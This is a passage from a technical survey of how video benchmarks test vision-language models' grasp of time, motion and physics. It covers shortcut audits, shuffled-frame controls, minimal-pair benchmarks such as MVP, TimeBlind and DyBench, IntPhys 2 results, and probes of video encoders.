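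On questions about the order of events, the models did worse with all the frames shuffled than with a single frame. For the single frame, Rahman used the first one in the clip, which tends to show whatever happened first. Using the middle frame would have removed that clue, so a single-frame score depends on which frame the tester picks.

TOMATO (2024) has 1,484 questions about how things move. *The Shape of Time* (2026) reproduces one about which way a person's hand moved, with the options left, right, left then right, right then left, and not at all. TOMATO has its own versions of the two gains, and *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a gap of 57.3% between people and models on the benchmark.

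Smaller open models still do badly on it. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models with eight or nine billion parameters. They scored 15.7%, 32.4% and 30.5% on questions about velocity and frequency, where guessing would score 24.4%. On rotation they scored between 23.4% and 25.2%, where guessing would score 20.0%.

The TOMATO prompt in *The Shape of Time* states that the frames are in chronological order. If a tester shuffles the frames but keeps that statement, it becomes false, which could account for some of any drop in performance.

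### What a drop shows, and what no drop shows

Song and colleagues ran the controls on one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in their audit of video benchmarks. The pattern of results differs considerably across four of the benchmarks (accuracy in %).

| Benchmark | No video | One frame | 32 frames | 32 shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 36 | 59 | 78 | 76 |
| NExT-QA | 46 | 72 | 81 | 84 |
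| TVBench | 37 | 37 | 50 | 37 |
| VSTAT | 38 | 37 | 41 | 40 |

On EgoSchema, the model does better when it sees more frames, but seeing them in order doesn't help. On NExT-QA, a single frame gives most of the gain from the full video. TVBench uses questions rebuilt to be hard to answer from a single frame or shuffled frames, and it works as intended. One frame gives no gain, and shuffling the frames removes all of the gain from the video.

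VSTAT's questions are designed so that a viewer has to follow the whole clip, and people score 90.5%. The model's four scores lie within four points of each other, but this doesn't show that the questions can be answered without the video. The model could not do the task in any condition, so shuffling the frames could hardly lower its score. A small order gain is informative only when the model does clearly better with the video than without it.

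Luan and colleagues reached the same conclusion by training three open models on 4,000 computer-generated motion clips. The models' average accuracy over four motion benchmarks rose by 7.6, 4.9 and 5.1 points, while the same training with shuffled frames changed it by less than one point. The largest gains, 14 to 22 points, came on TOMATO, and the trained models lost their advantage when the test frames were shuffled or reversed. The questions therefore needed frame order, but the untrained models made little use of it.

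They also state a condition under which shuffling must destroy the answer. Let M(V) be the frames of clip V without their order, and let c and c′ be two possible answers to question q. The condition is:

P(M(V) | q, c) = P(M(V) | q, c′)

If any given set of frames is equally likely under both answers, a model that sees the frames without their order can do no better than always giving the more common answer. Reversing clips is one way to meet this condition. A clip of a ball speeding up, played backwards, shows a ball slowing down, and both versions contain the same frames. If a test includes both versions equally often, a model given shuffled frames has an expected accuracy of 50% when choosing between those two answers.

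Even when frame order matters in each clip, a model may be able to answer without using it. For example, if the accelerating balls in a dataset also tend to travel further, the model can identify them by distance.

*RTime-QA* (2025) tests models on pairs of forward and reversed clips and counts a pair as correct only if the model is right on both. Several open models got 34.1% to 66.8% of the pairs right with 32 ordered frames, but 3.4% to 7.4% with the same frames shuffled. With only the first and last frames they got 4.8% to 18.2%, so comparing the start with the end was not enough.

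Other tests are much less sensitive to these changes. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) compared forward, reversed and shuffled frames on eight benchmarks. Frame order mattered on Vinoground, TempCompass and TVBench but made almost no difference on VITATECS. In *Video-HOCA* (2026), a test about physically impossible events, cutting the input to the middle frame lowered a large open model's scores on every task that needed reasoning. Shuffling the 16 input frames left its scores on two of those tasks nearly unchanged and clearly lowered its score on another.

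A drop in accuracy on rearranged frames does not show how the model was reading their order. A VLM attaches a position number to each visual token, and these numbers normally follow the new sequence when a tester rearranges the frames. Rahman reversed the frames but kept their original numbers, so the numbers still gave the original order. In one clip, a background changes from pink to blue, so the reversed frames show blue to pink. Qwen3-VL answered "blue to pink", following the pictures. Molmo2 answered "pink to blue", the original order, but it reported reversed clips correctly when the numbers matched the reversed order.

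Both families had multi-frame gains of about 20 points, so they would have scored the same on that measure. Rahman also found that most of the models are biased towards events running forwards. In six of the seven models, 59% to 75% of errors on reversed clips matched the answer for the forward version, compared with about 37% expected from random errors.

### Five levels of attack on 115 benchmarks

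Most audits apply one or two of these controls to a few benchmarks. In October 2026, Song and colleagues applied all of them to 115 benchmarks with the same protocol. They started from 605 video benchmarks released in the previous five years and kept the English multiple-choice ones that had public data and did not need sound. They took up to 300 questions from each.

For a benchmark B with chance accuracy c and a set A of attackers, the models and rules that try the shortcuts, the exploitability is:

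ε(B) = max over a in A of accuracy(a) − c

There are five levels of attackers, and each includes all the attackers in the levels below it, so exploitability never decreases from one level to the next.

| Level | New attackers at this level | Benchmarks that first break here |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Always choosing the most frequent answer position; Claude Opus 5 reading only the options | 17 |
| Text | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 reading the question and options | 13 |
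| Pool | Copying or learning from the answers to other questions in the benchmark | 5 |
| Frame | Gemini 3.5 Flash with the middle frame; Claude Opus 5 with a caption of each of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B with 32 shuffled frames, or with a tenth of the clip | 15 |
| None | | 38 |

A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best attacker comes close to a reference model that has the video. The reference is Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. If its accuracy is s*, the rule is:

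ε ≥ s* − c − 5 points

If chance is 25% and the reference scores 70%, the benchmark counts as broken once an attacker reaches 65%, which is 40 points above chance and 5 points below the reference. That 5-point gap is about the 95% sampling margin for an accuracy measured on 300 questions.

Thirty-five of the 115 benchmarks break under attacks that use no video frames. The pool level works because many benchmarks repeat questions in nearly the same words. For example, two TimeScope items ask what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, with identical options and the same answer.

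The rule has a weakness that affects the option level most. If the reference model scores within five points of chance, the right-hand side falls to zero or below, and the benchmark breaks at the first level even if its options give no clue to the answers. Song and colleagues note that option breaks are especially common when the reference model scores near chance. A break can therefore mean either that the questions are easy to exploit or that they were too hard for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

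TempCompass also fails at the option level, although Rahman found gains of 15 to 17 points from frame order on it. The failure may be partly due to its low reference score in the audit, only 42% accuracy with 32 frames.

Among the 78 benchmarks with complete frame-level results, one frame came within five points of the reference on 8, and captions did so on 23. Captions beat the video on 9. An example from NExT-QA shows how captions can be enough. The question is about why a blade stopped moving, and the answer options are a baby, a man, a lady, a girl or an empty battery. The 32 captions describe a man with a small drone in a garden and never mention a baby, a lady or a girl. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the man, but it could do so without knowing how the blade stopped, because he was the only person in the options whom the captions mentioned.

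The comparison is not quite even, because Claude Opus 5, which read the captions, is a stronger model than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which watched the video. When Song and colleagues also used Claude Opus 5 as the reference, frame-level breaks fell from 27 to 22 and the number of unbroken benchmarks rose from 38 to 48.

Shuffling the frames had surprisingly little effect. Of the 53 benchmarks that remained after the first four levels, 51 had results for both order-level tests. On these, models kept a median 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled and 78% when they saw only a single tenth of the clip. These percentages include the points a model would earn by guessing, so they understate the losses. On TVBench, shuffling cut accuracy with 32 frames from 63% to about 30%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. The model lost its entire advantage over guessing but still kept 48%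 of its original accuracy.

### Which benchmarks break, and where

Song and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by the ability that most of their questions require.

| Group | Benchmarks | Option | Text | Pool | Frame | Order | Unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 45 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 17 | 6 | 13 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 32 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Spatial and physical | 20 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
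| Temporal | 18 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Perception benchmarks can mostly be answered from a single frame or a caption, since recognising an object seldom takes more than one picture. Reasoning benchmarks can often be answered from text or captions that already contain the facts. Of the 18 temporal benchmarks, ten resist such shortcuts at every level, while six can be answered from the answer options alone.

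Not every break undermines what a benchmark was designed to measure. Frame order need not matter in a test of object recognition, and a test of medical knowledge may require the model to know things without the video. Song and colleagues therefore recounted, applying shuffled and shortened clips only to the temporal group and dropping the text-only readers for the reasoning and knowledge groups. The number of unbroken benchmarks rose from 38 to 53, because all 15 order-level breaks had been outside the temporal group. Twenty-nine benchmarks still broke without any frames.

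Of the 89 benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 30 (34%) break before any visual input, compared with five of the 26 (19%) released up to 2024. Nearly all of the increase comes from the text and pool levels, where newer benchmarks account for 17 of the 18 breaks. Language models now write or polish many of the questions, and Song and colleagues suggest that this leaves the answer recoverable from the text.

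The trend ran in the same direction at tolerances of 3 and 8 points, and with Claude Opus 5 as the reference. But with only 26 older benchmarks, a difference between 19% and 34% could easily be chance. The counts also depend heavily on the tolerance, with 45 benchmarks unbroken at 3 points and only 19 at 8 points. A stronger attacker could also break some of the 38 benchmarks originally counted as unbroken.

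### The 840 questions that survived

Song and colleagues also used the attackers to build a new test called Video-Index. They screened 381,614 multiple-choice questions from 112 of the benchmarks. They discarded every question that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the options, the text or one frame, and every question that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B could answer from 32 frames, in order or shuffled. This removed 76% of the distinct questions. From the rest, they took the 3,000 that were hardest for the attackers, used Claude Opus 5 to check the answers against the frames, and kept 210 for each of the four groups.

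The tests used two setups. With fixed input, a model received at most 512 small frames, one for each second of video. Agents used software tools to pull frames from a copy of the video stored at two frames per second, and could crop and enlarge them.

| System | Input | All questions | Temporal questions | Without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Tools | 79.3 | 83.7 | 18.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Tools | 71.5 | 77.7 | 20.7 |
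| Claude Opus 5 | Tools | 70.6 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed | 56.8 | 56.2 | 21.3 |
| Human volunteers | | 55.0 | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 54.7 | 59.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Tools | 22.5 | 30.0 | 17.5 |
| Molmo2-8B, the best of nine open models | Fixed | 19.0 | 16.2 | 4.8 |

Little of the leading agents' scores comes from text. GPT-6 Astra gains 60.6 points from the video, and it beats the human volunteers in all four groups. On the questions that Claude Opus 5 answered both with and without tools, tools raised its accuracy by 19.8 points. That gain comes from both searching and seeing sharper, more frequent frames, and the test does not separate the two effects.

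One item shows a butterfly's emergence in reverse, and models must identify the transformation taking place. With tools, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 correctly answered that the butterfly turns back into an insect in the cocoon. Claude Opus 5 with fixed input and all nine open models chose the usual direction. In another item, no system correctly counted the price tags that the camera wearer touched after closing a drawer.

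The agents do outperform the open models, but the gap is probably exaggerated. Two small open models screened the questions, so the set consists largely of ones that such models get wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 9.5% with the video and 1.4% without it, far below guessing, as one would expect of a model tested on questions selected because it got them wrong. Using Claude Opus 5 to check the answers may also have tilted the set slightly towards questions that Claude models read correctly, though GPT-6 Astra still came out ahead.

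### Videos in which no single frame holds the answer

Researchers can build a test that requires temporal information either by filtering existing questions or by designing videos in which every frame is useless on its own.

VET-Bench uses the shell game, in which a ball goes under one of several identical cups and the cups change places. For *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) generated 50 videos of this game and 50 of a similar one with face-down cards. Each video has three objects and five swaps and lasts about 12 seconds. Once the target is hidden, no single frame shows which object it is or shows a swap.

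The game stays solvable because it limits how far an object can move between frames. If d is the largest such movement and Δ is the smallest distance between two objects, the rule is 2d < Δ, so each object is always closest to its own previous position. Every swap lasts two seconds, so even a model that samples one frame per second gets the minimum number of frames it needs.

Every model tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, including Gemini 3 Pro at 34%. Most models were nearly perfect with no swaps, but a single swap caused a large drop. Gemini 3 Pro wrote plausible lists of swaps, but many of them had never happened.

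Older benchmarks had hidden this weakness. The Perception Test includes 189 filmed cup games, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 80%. In some, the cups are transparent or look different. When Liu and Lee kept only the 65 videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, the model's score fell to 31%.

VideoReasonBench, a 2025 test with 240 clips, has similar games, but arrows on the frames mark each swap. A model can read the arrows as a list of moves and work out the result without seeing any motion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56% on VideoReasonBench and close to chance on VET-Bench.

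Assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, Liu and Lee also prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long videos unless it writes out intermediate steps. The proof does not cover three cups and five swaps, so it does not explain the failures on VET-Bench.

Their most useful result concerns Molmo2, which can follow an object and write down its coordinates every half second but does not do so when asked an ordinary question. Training it on about 300 text-only examples to write the track before answering raised its accuracy from near chance to 91%. Since the training contained no video, the model must already have been able to follow the cups, and its original score reflected its failure to use that ability when answering.

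*Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* extends the idea to more varied material with VSTAT, a benchmark of 834 clips and 1,500 questions. The clips are computer-generated, taken from YouTube or recorded by the designers. The questions ask, for example, how many pages someone turned, what word someone typed, or where one piece of a Rubik's cube ended up. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4, compared with 90.5 for people and a baseline of 37.8 for always giving the most frequent answer. Adjusted for that baseline, its score is about 11 out of 100. Every open model scored below the baseline.

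The benchmark's designers ran two experiments to find the cause. They first repeated each frame of some five-second clips five times, so that the model's sampling could not skip an event. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose only from 51.4 to 53.6, against a baseline of 39.2. They then replaced the videos in three simple computer-generated tasks with written transcripts. In one task, a die rolls across a surface and the model has to count how often a given face lands on the bottom. With a transcript of the visible faces and each roll, the leading models made no mistakes, but on videos longer than ten seconds they did no better than guessing. At least on these simple tasks, then, the models could keep track of the events but failed to recognise them in video. A manual check of Gemini's errors across the benchmark also attributed more than half to misrecognised events.

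Tools did not help much when the designers tried them on 39 questions. Codex with GPT-5 scored 53.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 37.6, against a baseline of 50.8. The sample is small, and both agents are older than the ones that lead on Video-Index. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the VSTAT tests, trails GPT-6 Astra by about 25 points on Video-Index, so the VSTAT and VET-Bench scores probably understate what the newest agents can do.

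## Pairs of nearly identical videos with different answers

A minimal pair is two nearly identical videos with the same question but different right answers, such as the two filmings of the glass. Both videos are intact, unlike those in the shuffled-frame control. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model answers correctly for both videos.

### Why pairs cancel shortcuts

A shortcut that uses only what the two videos have in common can get at most one right, as with the paired photographs in VQA v2.

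Suppose each question has two options. A model really tells apart a share d of the pairs and gives the same answer to both videos in the rest. Then:

accuracy per question = d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.5 + d/2

pair accuracy = d

A model that scores 70% per question may therefore be telling apart only 40% of the pairs. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this formula almost exactly. On its two-option questions about the order of events, GPT-5.1 answered 78.5% of the questions correctly and got both questions right in 57.0% of the pairs, and 0.5 + 0.570/2 is 0.785. In the other 43% of pairs, it gave the same answer to both videos.

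Models do not always fail so neatly. One that flips a coin for each video it can't judge gets a quarter of those pairs right by luck. With d at 40%, its accuracy per question is still 70%, but its pair accuracy is 55%. A more general relation holds for any model and any number of options:

s = 2 × (a − p)

Here a is accuracy per question, p is pair accuracy, and s is the share of pairs in which the model got exactly one answer right. With two options, a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer twice, so readers can calculate how often this happened from the published values of a and p.

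Random guessing gets both answers right in 25% of two-option pairs, while giving the same answer to both videos always fails. A pair accuracy below 25% therefore usually means that the model based its answers on something the two videos share.

### MVP

Krojer et al. built Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) from nine existing video collections. It has about 55,000 questions in 27,400 pairs, which the dataset card on Hugging Face (*minimal_video_pairs*) divides into four groups.

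| Group | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robots moving objects | 25,796 | 47% |
| People handling objects | 14,046 | 26% |
| Intuitive physics and collisions | 12,220 | 22% |
| Temporal reasoning | 2,766 | 5% |

People got 92.9% on MVP, against 25% for random guessing. The best open model at the benchmark's release in June 2025 got 40.2%. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the model gets about 20 and people get about 91. A model that gets 40.2% of pairs right could get as many as 70.1% of the individual questions right, so it could have looked fairly competent if the test had scored each video separately.

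If every question counts equally, clips of robots pushing things around a table account for nearly half the total score, and temporal reasoning hardly affects it. The physics group draws on four older tests, including CLEVRER and IntPhys, and most of its questions are about whether an event is physically possible.

### TimeBlind and scoring in groups

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second question to each pair. In one example, a girl walking in a park speeds up in one video and slows down in the other. The questions are "Does the girl gradually speed up?" and "Does the girl gradually slow down?", so each question has opposite answers for the two videos. The benchmark has 600 such sets, or 2,400 combinations of a video and a question.

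A language model drafted the descriptions and questions. The researchers then searched the internet for matching clips, simulated them, or had people film them. The filmed clips make up 57.7% of the videos. Two annotators independently checked each set and kept it only if both approved every combination. They checked that the objects and backgrounds were identical, that the videos differed only in the intended aspect of time, and that the questions were clear and had correct answers.

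Li and colleagues report four scores for each model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Single answers | One question, both videos | One video, both questions | All four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 60.2 | 66.0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 58.5 | 67.2 | 46.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7 | 41.0 | 52.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9 | 38.1 | 51.7 | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 30.6 | 38.5 | 13.6 |
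| Keye-VL-1.5-8B | 55.6 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| People | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

Keye-VL-1.5, an open model, beats chance on single answers but answers a given question correctly for both videos in only 17.5% of pairs, which is below chance. By the formula above, it gave the same answer to both videos 76% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 3 Pro.

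Every model answered both questions about one video correctly more often than it answered one question correctly for both videos. A model with a fixed expectation would show this pattern. If it always answers as though walkers speed up, it answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other for both videos. Both answers are right for the video in which the girl speeds up and wrong for the other. Adding the second video therefore does more to expose such a model than adding an opposite question about the first.

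The best models struggled most with how an event unfolds. Gemini 3 Pro got all four answers right on 49.5% of the sets about which event happened, but on 37.3% of those about qualities such as speed and force. GPT-5's scores were 58.3% and 32.4%. The models received one frame per second, which is sparse for judging speed or force in clips that mostly last under 15 seconds. Li and colleagues tried more frames and more reasoning before the answer, but report that performance stayed poor, with GPT-5 gaining only 3.3 points.

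Du and colleagues later ran TimeBlind with 32 frames per clip. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45.5% of the sets right and GPT-5.1 got 27.0%, both lower than their predecessors' scores in the table. The drop probably reflects the test settings at least as much as the models, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored 19.7% in one paper and 27.8% in the other. Neither paper tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which led on Video-Index, so these scores may not carry over to the newest systems.

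Counting four answers as a single result is a form of group scoring, which Video-MME v2 extends from paired clips to groups of related questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 68.2% on that benchmark with the full video, but this figure counts each question separately, so the share of groups it got entirely right could be much lower. If each group had four questions, the model would get every question right in 22% of groups (0.682⁴) if its correct answers fell at random, and in 68% if it always got a group entirely right or entirely wrong.

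The same calculation for TimeBlind shows that GPT-5's right answers do cluster. GPT-5 got 77.3% of single answers right, so it would get 36% of sets fully right if its answers were independent. It actually got 46.3%. One would expect this clustering from a model that follows some videos well and others hardly at all.

### DyBench

Finding or filming matched videos is slow. Du and colleagues made 1,507 pairs for their benchmark, DyBench, by altering existing clips in three ways:

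- For reversible actions, such as opening and closing or a flower blooming, they played the clip backwards.
- For direction of movement, they mirrored the clip from left to right and sometimes reversed it too.
- For the order of two events, they joined two segments in one order and then in the other.

The number of options varies, so chance does too. The table gives accuracy per question and, after the slash, pair accuracy.

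| Task | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | 33.3 / 11.1 | 80.7 / 66.0 | 96.1 / 92.3 | 83.3 / 70.8 |
| Direction of movement | 25.0 / 6.3 | 31.2 / 9.6 | 57.7 / 36.8 | 40.8 / 18.2 |
| Order of events | 50.0 / 25.0 | 78.5 / 57.0 | 91.9 / 84.3 | 79.5 / 59.7 |
| All | 35.1 / 13.3 | 63.7 / 44.9 | 82.2 / 71.7 | 68.2 / 50.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly solves the reversible actions, while GPT-5.1 barely beats guessing on which way something moves.

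The pairs block the shortcuts that the earlier controls test for. Du and colleagues repeated the test with one random frame, with shuffled frames and with text only. None of the three models in the table got more than 10.2% of the pairs right in any of these conditions, below the 13.3% expected from guessing. From the text alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 42.8% of single questions correctly, above the 35.1% expected by chance, but got only 6.1% of the pairs right. A model that reads identical text for both videos should give the same answer twice and get the pair wrong, but it can get some pairs right from text alone because their options appear in a different order for each video.

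Du and colleagues also report accuracy on the original clips alone, so accuracy on the altered clips can be calculated from the total. GPT-5.1 scored 76.7% on the originals and about 51% on the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.3% and 76%, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.9% and 57.5%. One explanation for the lower scores on the altered clips is the bias towards events running forwards that Rahman found. Another is that the original clips may have been in some models' training data, since several come from widely used public datasets.

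Du and colleagues also used DyBench to test a training method. They made a mirrored or reversed copy of each training video, and a text-only model judged from the question and answer whether the edit should change the answer. The training rewarded the vision-language model for answering correctly on the original and for changing or keeping its answer on the copy in line with that judgment, so nobody had to label the copies.

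This raised the pair accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 50.4% to 58.1%, compared with 52.4% for ordinary training on the same questions. Pair accuracy on the order of events rose from 59.7% to 70.5%, although the training had never included reordered segments. On direction of movement it rose only slightly, from 18.2% to 19.8%, although the training had included mirrored clips. The model's score on TimeBlind, which Du and colleagues did not build, also rose, from 27.8% to 36.0%.

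### Possible and impossible events

The same design can test whether a model detects physically impossible events. Psychologists who study infants show them an ordinary event and an impossible one, and treat longer looking at the impossible one as a sign of surprise. The IntPhys benchmark adapted this method for AI with simple computer-generated scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor made with a game engine, with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer.

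Each scene consists of four clips, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick blocks the path, the ball should hit it and change course, so a clip where it passes straight through is impossible. If there is no brick, the ball should roll straight on, so a clip where it suddenly changes course is impossible. A model that judges by the ball's path alone gets half the clips right, the score expected from guessing, because each path is possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

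The scenes cover four principles, which Bordes and colleagues take from research on early childhood:

- Permanence: objects continue to exist when they are out of sight.
- Immutability: objects keep their shape and structure.
- Continuity: objects move smoothly through space and time, without jumps.
- Solidity: objects can't pass through one another.

GRIP-V also contains rule violations, but injects them into its own simulated scenes.

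People rated each clip for plausibility on a four-point scale, and a majority vote of three decided the result. The vision-language models said whether each clip was plausible. The other models in the table predict video and cannot answer in words, so Bordes and colleagues measured how much each clip violated the models' predictions. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Model | Type | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
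|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Vision-language | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Vision-language | 55.8 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| V-JEPA | Video prediction | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video prediction | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | Video prediction | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| People | | | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA had practically solved the original test but fell almost to chance on the new one. Bordes and colleagues point to the longer time objects spend hidden, which demands more memory, but the scenes also differ in realism and camera movement. The vision-language models were close to chance on both versions.

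The main-set scores slightly overstate performance because they come from each model's best run across about a dozen combinations of settings. The choice of prompt had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, did better when it had to answer "yes" or "no" than "1" or "0". Most models did worse when given more frames. Bordes and colleagues also rendered five scenes three times each, with differences that people hardly notice, such as drifting clouds, and counted a model as right only if it was right on all three copies. Models were very sensitive to these differences, which suggests some of their correct answers were nearly accidental. All the vision-language models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

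### Asking a model or probing an encoder

Researchers can test a video encoder without a language model by measuring its surprise. V-JEPA learned from video by predicting its own internal representation of the hidden parts of a clip, rather than their pixels. Testers cut a clip into short overlapping windows, and the model predicts the later part of each window from the earlier part. Surprise is the prediction error averaged over the clip. The model passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip than for the possible one. The test requires no training on the benchmark.

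Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used this method to test whether better training footage would help in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three small children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours, scored 52%, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. In the pairs they examined, the surprise curves of the possible and impossible clips looked similar, so a small amount of noise can decide which clip has the higher average.

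A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an answer from the encoder's output while the encoder stays fixed. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, trained probes on IntPhys 2 and on 4,943 pairs from MVP whose question is whether an event is plausible. The probe never receives the question. They compared a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the averaged output, with an attentive probe, which can compare different moments of the clip.

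| Encoder | MVP pairs, linear probe | MVP pairs, attentive probe | The same with shuffled frames | The same with one frame | IntPhys 2 scenes, attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 95.0 | 72.1 | 10.6 | 64.7 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 91.9 | 69.8 | 16.5 | 73.9 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 83.0 | 35.0 | 9.8 | 48.4 |

The scores with shuffled frames and with one frame come from a single training run, and the others are averages of three. VideoMAE learned by filling in missing parts of videos, and LTX-Video is a video generator. A scene in IntPhys 2 counts as correct only if the probe rates both possible clips above both impossible ones, which a random ranking does one time in six. The test set has 51 scenes, so each scene changes the score by about two points.

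These results look far better than those from surprise. With an attentive probe, V-JEPA 2 classified 82.8% of single IntPhys 2 clips correctly in one run, compared with the 57.5% that Bordes and colleagues got by measuring the surprise of a smaller version. This is probably mainly because the probe learns from labelled examples. It trained on 604 IntPhys 2 clips and was tested on other scenes from the same collection, so it could learn what an impossible event looks like there. The vision-language models in the earlier table had no such examples.

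A probe can also succeed by learning an artefact of the benchmark, as blind models did when Brown and colleagues trained them on test questions in their audit. Punzo and colleagues tried to rule this out by shuffling the training labels within each pair or scene. Scores fell sharply, with V-JEPA dropping from 95.1% to 10.1% of the MVP pairs, and they conclude that the probes were not merely learning artefacts. The control shows that the probe can't reach a high score by memorising. But shuffling breaks the link between the plausibility labels and any editing traces, as well as the link between the labels and physics, so a probe that relied on those traces would also score poorly.

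The results with shuffled frames also suggest that the probes rely on more than how events unfold. With the frames shuffled, V-JEPA still got 72.1% of the MVP pairs right, and a later version, V-JEPA 2.1, did no worse on IntPhys 2. Several frames are clearly necessary, since one frame gives less than the 25% expected from guessing. An object that appears in some frames but not others may be enough to mark a clip as impossible, whatever the order.

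The opposite disagreement is also possible, where the encoder has the information but the language model answers incorrectly. A probe can detect the information but doesn't test whether the model uses it. The connector may lose the information, or the language model may not use it when answering, as happened with Molmo2 in the shell game.

The two methods have also mostly examined different systems. The encoders in the table are not the ones inside Gemini or GPT-5, so a high probe score for V-JEPA is no evidence that those models perceive the same things. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) reports leading results on Perception Test and TempCompass for V-JEPA 2 joined to a language model. But joining the two requires further training, which Punzo and colleagues avoided because they wanted to measure only what the encoder had already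 learned.

### Where pairs can still mislead

Minimal pairs block answers based on appearance alone, as Wu and colleagues claim, but only where the two clips look the same, and editing can introduce differences. *Vinoground* (2024) criticises earlier tests that swapped the order of two unrelated clips, because the result looked unnatural and was easy to tell from the original. DyBench also joins segments in both orders, but both versions of each pair contain a join, so a model cannot use the join to tell them apart. Reversal is harder to disguise. Smoke sinking back into a chimney shows that the clip is running backwards, and a model that notices this could work out the expected answer. The lower scores on the altered clips suggest that the models in the DyBench tests mostly did not do this.

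Reversed pairs allow another shortcut. A clip of someone opening a drawer ends with the drawer open, and the same clip played backwards ends with it closed. A model that uses only the last frame, and knows that it is the last, can answer both correctly without following any motion. The single-frame control on DyBench does not rule this out, because it used a random frame. Direction of movement is harder to infer from the last frame, and models do much worse on it.

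Most pairs test whether a model perceives a difference, which is only part of causal reasoning. A model can tell a drawer opening from one closing without knowing why it moved. Identifying what caused an event is one of TimeBlind's eleven categories, but DyBench has no such task. Punzo and colleagues say that neither IntPhys 2 nor MVP requires exact prediction or reasoning about counterfactuals, and they limit their claims to physical plausibility. A model might see that the glass moves more slowly in the second clip and still be unable to work out that it would have stopped. A pair tests that step only if the question is about what would have happened. Even then, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show poor reasoning, because the model may have misjudged the speed.

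Unclear questions also lower scores more when they are paired, because one wrong or debatable answer in the key can make a viewer fail the whole pair. If the key were wrong or debatable on 3.6% of the questions, independently of each other, a perfect viewer would get about 92.9% of the pairs, which is the human score on MVP, though human lapses could produce the same figure. On IntPhys 2, people were least accurate, at 90.4%, on changes to an object's shape or structure filmed with a moving camera, where a real change is easy to confuse with a new viewing angle.

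The way some pairs are made leaves their answers in doubt. DyBench's list of reversible actions gives throwing as the opposite of lifting, but a lift played backwards usually shows someone lowering an object. Du and colleagues checked every pair by hand and discarded those with an unclear answer, which may have removed such cases. TimeBlind is stricter and requires two annotators to approve everything. People get 98.2% of its sets right, so unclear items can explain very little of the 50-point gap between people and Gemini 3 Pro.

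## What-if questions in simulated scenes

In a simulated scene, a program can calculate the answer to a what-if question, such as what would have happened to a glass if a hand had not been there. For filmed footage, someone has to judge the answer, because the camera recorded only what did happen.

### Changing one thing and running the scene again

A physics simulator stores a scene as numbers: where each object is, how fast it is moving, how heavy it is and how much friction it meets. A set of rules turns these numbers into the state a fraction of a second later, and repeating the step gives the whole course of events. Drawing each state as a picture gives the clip. For a counterfactual question, the program returns to the stored starting state, changes one thing, runs the same rules again and reads the answer off the second run. In symbols:

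clip = draw(F(s))

answer = q(F(s′))

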